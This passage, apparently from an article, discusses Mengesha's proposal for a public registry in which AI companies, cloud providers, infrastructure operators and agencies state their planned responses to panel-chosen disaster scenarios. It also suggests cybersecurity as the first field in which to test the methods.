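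The practical part of the proposal is a public registry. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then state what they would do in each one, what would make them act and what resources they would commit. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Participants might post bonds they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

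Mengesha expects companies to resist, because a written trigger limits their freedom and a false alarm damages trust. But they also have a reason to take part, since seeing other organisations' plans could reduce their doubt that others will contribute. In experiments where groups must pay to avoid a disaster, cooperation collapses when nobody knows where the threshold lies, partly because people doubt that others will pay.

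The registry could include only scenarios that somebody has imagined, but it could still help with unlisted hazards if analysts compared the responses across scenarios. A backup communications network that appears in plans for a pandemic, a cyberattack and a power failure is a better candidate for generic preparedness than a measure that appears in only one plan. This comparison would be a modest use of RDM, and it would not require anyone to estimate the chance of each scenario.

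Mengesha's registry is still only a proposal. Cybersecurity seems the best place to try the methods first, because results arrive much sooner than in climate policy or pandemic planning. A government could record its known weaknesses and each method's advice in January, then check in December how much of the damage came from weaknesses on the list. It could then estimate m without looking back over decades of risk registers.
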